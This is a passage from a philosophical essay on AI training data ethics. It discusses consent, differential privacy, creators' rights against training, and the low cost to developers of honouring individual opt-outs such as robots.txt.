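
Even if the decision belongs to the blogger, she may be unable to give meaningful consent, because nobody can tell her what she would be agreeing to. Pistilli and Trevelin describe three difficulties. The "scope problem" is that people can't foresee the uses of a general model. A voice actor who agrees to let a model narrate audiobooks in her voice may later hear it give financial advice or make political endorsements. The "temporality problem" is that she can't effectively withdraw her consent, because her recordings have already shaped the model and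 other developers may have trained on its output. The "autonomy trap" is that agreeing now can reduce a person's choices later. For example, people who share their financial histories may help build a lending model that then classes them as bad risks.

Philosophers raised similar doubts about consent before chatbots existed. In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific, and that more specific consent isn't always better. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) argues that consent provides only limited justification, and perhaps less once computers handle personal data. One difficulty is that people agree to an action under a particular description, so a customer who agrees to let a company "improve our services" has not obviously agreed to let it train a chatbot on her messages.

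DP helps with some of this. Pistilli and Trevelin count Apple's use of it as a step forward that still runs into the basic limits of consent, but it can ease two of their three problems. If a developer treated all the actor's recordings as one unit and used a small ε, the model would be hardly more likely to speak in her voice than if she had never recorded anything. She wouldn't need to foresee every misuse, because the limit covers them all. (The model would also be useless for narrating audiobooks in her voice, which is what she agreed to.)

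Changing her mind would also matter less, since the model would already be close to one trained without her. Other methods try to achieve this after training. One, SISA, divides the data into separate parts so that the developer doesn't have to retrain on everything when somebody withdraws. But DP does not help the people with bad credit scores, because the lending model would have learned the same pattern from everyone else.

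Differential privacy can therefore make consent more meaningful by reducing how much a person has to understand before agreeing, which is a reason to use it when asking for consent. Gertrude, for example, used her worst-case figure of $20 to decide whether to join the heart study.

The difficulty of obtaining informed consent doesn't justify ignoring a refusal. A person has to know roughly what something is to validly agree to it, but can decline it without understanding it. If a patient can't follow the explanation of a drug trial, she can't validly agree to join, and doctors can't enrol her on the grounds that her refusal was also uninformed. If nobody can give valid consent to open-ended training, developers need some other justification for it, such as a law or a public decision.

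### What creators can claim

According to *Don't train your model on my novel*, a sizeable minority of recent novels have statements on their copyright pages forbidding anyone to train generative AI on them. These statements probably have no legal force, so the novelists need a moral argument that they should decide whether their work is used for training.

Goetze concludes in *AI Art is Theft* (2024) that AI image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. The philosopher E. Shoemaker (2024) disagrees. Shoemaker imagines an artist, David Davidson, who finds that Midjourney, an image generator trained partly on his pictures, can imitate his style in seconds. David may lose commissions, other people are profiting from his work without paying him, and he no longer controls which pictures exist in his style.

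Shoemaker takes the loss of income seriously but doesn't think it resembles theft, since weavers had the same complaint about power looms. David's work was used without payment, but human artists also learn from earlier art without paying for it. A right against every such use would work like a patent, and struggling artists would probably pay more in licence fees to the big sellers of art than they received. A right to control a style would also forbid much of what human artists do.

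On Ripstein's account of freedom, a rival who makes your goals harder to achieve hasn't interfered with your freedom. The account therefore gives little support to David's complaint about income lost to competition. It fits the blogger's complaint that somebody used her posts against her wishes much better.

Shoemaker relies on the claim that image generators don't contain copies of the pictures they learned from, and compares them to a notebook in which a visitor to the Louvre has recorded the heights, materials and curves of the sculptures. For language models, at least, this is too simple, since Llama 3.1 70B has memorized nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. A strong DP guarantee would make the comparison much more accurate and so strengthen Shoemaker's argument at its weakest point, but it wouldn't restore the commissions David lost.

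Shoemaker's argument leaves creators needing a right that lets them restrict AI training but not human learning. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, discusses two attempts to find one, both from an article James McIntyre published the same year.

McIntyre first supposes that creators have a broad, patent-like right over their work that covers learning from it. When people do the learning, their freedom of thought usually outweighs this right. An AI model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so the creator's right still applies to it. McIntyre ultimately doubts that creators have such a broad right. The argument also overlooks the people who build and use models, who do have freedom of thought. If a linguist trains a small model to study how people write, her freedom of thought may extend to her use of the model.

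In a second argument, McIntyre compares websites to art galleries. A gallery owner may forbid photography while letting visitors look at the paintings. Likewise, a website owner may forbid crawlers that collect training data while letting people read the pages.

This argument fits the blogger's case well. She runs her own site, and her robots.txt file works like a gallery's sign banning cameras. The argument also gives her a reason to object that doesn't depend on harm or on ε. A visitor who ignores the sign and photographs a painting has broken the gallery's rule, and the gallery can ask him to leave, even if he blends the photograph with a million others until no trace of the painting is visible.

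But the right belongs to whoever runs the site, who often isn't the creator. McIntyre replies that creators can sometimes negotiate protection with site owners. Bozenhard answers that only a few famous artists have such influence over a prestigious gallery or a large platform. Meta trains AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. An illustrator who leaves Instagram in protest may lose most of her audience. Even the blogger's sign covers only her own site, not copies of her posts that a developer finds elsewhere.

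Bozenhard's alternative is "inspirational responsibility", creators' responsibility for how they use other people's work. We can praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses* and blame a plagiarist, and either could explain why they used the earlier work as they did. An AI model can't take praise or blame, or justify what it learned. Bozenhard thinks creative life depends on this kind of accountability, and that its absence is a good reason to restrict AI training without restricting human learning.

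Bozenhard considers the obvious objection that the model's developers can answer for what they trained it on, and replies that responsibility might then be spread across too many people. That reply is weak in the blogger's case, where one company decided to ignore her file. Bozenhard also leaves open what property right would follow from the idea. So far, McIntyre's gallery comparison gives people who run their own sites a fairly good claim, but other creators still lack a convincing general right to forbid training.

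*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right for copyright holders over the use of their work in AI training. Lawmakers could create such a right and treat differentially private training differently from ordinary training, but they would have to decide whether the right was meant to protect creators' income, their control over their work, or both.

### The low cost of honouring one refusal

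*Permission to Learn*, a report from the British think tank Onward, argues against requiring developers to get licences, partly because any individual work has a low marginal value. The same fact can support the blogger, because if her posts make almost no difference to the model, the developer loses almost nothing by leaving them out.

DP even puts a number on this. Let v be what the model turns out to be worth to the developer, and assume that v is never negative and that δ = 0. Then

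expected v without her posts ≥ e^−ε × expected v with them.

If ε is 0.01 for all her posts together, leaving them out can reduce the model's expected value by at most about 1%. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 10%. The real loss from leaving out one blog would be far smaller. So a developer that cites a small ε to show that she has nothing to complain about can't also say that it badly needs her posts.

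When so little is at stake on either side, that is normally a reason to respect the other person's wishes, though the defender might answer that it hardly matters what the developer does. If a friend asks you to take her picture out of a slideshow of 1,000 holiday photos, you would probably do it, and agreeing is easier because nobody will miss the picture.

A better answer is that the developer has to find her data before it can leave it out. This is easy if she refuses in advance and in a form that software can read, because a crawler only has to check one small file on her site. Finding every page that has quoted her, or everything other people have written about her, is much harder. Pistilli and Trevelin note that ordinary processing of training data often obscures where it came from, which makes late refusals even harder to honour. But a developer that scraped first and kept poor records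 is partly to blame for that difficulty.

Many refusals together could also affect a model far more than one would, since differential privacy's limit on influence weakens as the group grows. Open Future's *AI and Creative Labor* describes a study of C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within about a year, the share of its most actively maintained and critical sources whose robots.txt files completely barred AI training rose from almost nothing to more than 28%. Archer and colleagues, in a paper Véliz summarizes, worry that some groups will opt out more than others and leave the data unrepresentative.

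The number of refusals depends heavily on how the developer asks. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* reports that when the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10% did, and points out that this doesn't match what creators say they want. If many of them would refuse but never get round to it, a developer can give up little by honouring every opt-out and still use a lot of work against its creators' wishes. Requiring active permission would protect those creators, but it would also leave out people who don't mind and never reply.

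Leaving out sites that refused has made models only slightly worse in measurements so far, except in fields such as medicine, but the loss could grow. A developer may then have a real argument against honouring every refusal. That argument depends on considering the refusals together, because leaving out everyone who refused can make the model much less valuable only if their combined data makes a large difference to it. The developer can't then also argue that nobody's data matters because each person's makes so little difference, just as Parfit's torturers can't excuse themselves by saying that no single button press noticeably increases anyone's pain.

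The difference made by the data of people who refused might harm none of them, and it might do a lot of good. If it helped doctors treat a rare disease, some people would think that justified overriding the refusals. But that argument would rest on how much the data is worth to everyone, and the small ε for each person would not support it.
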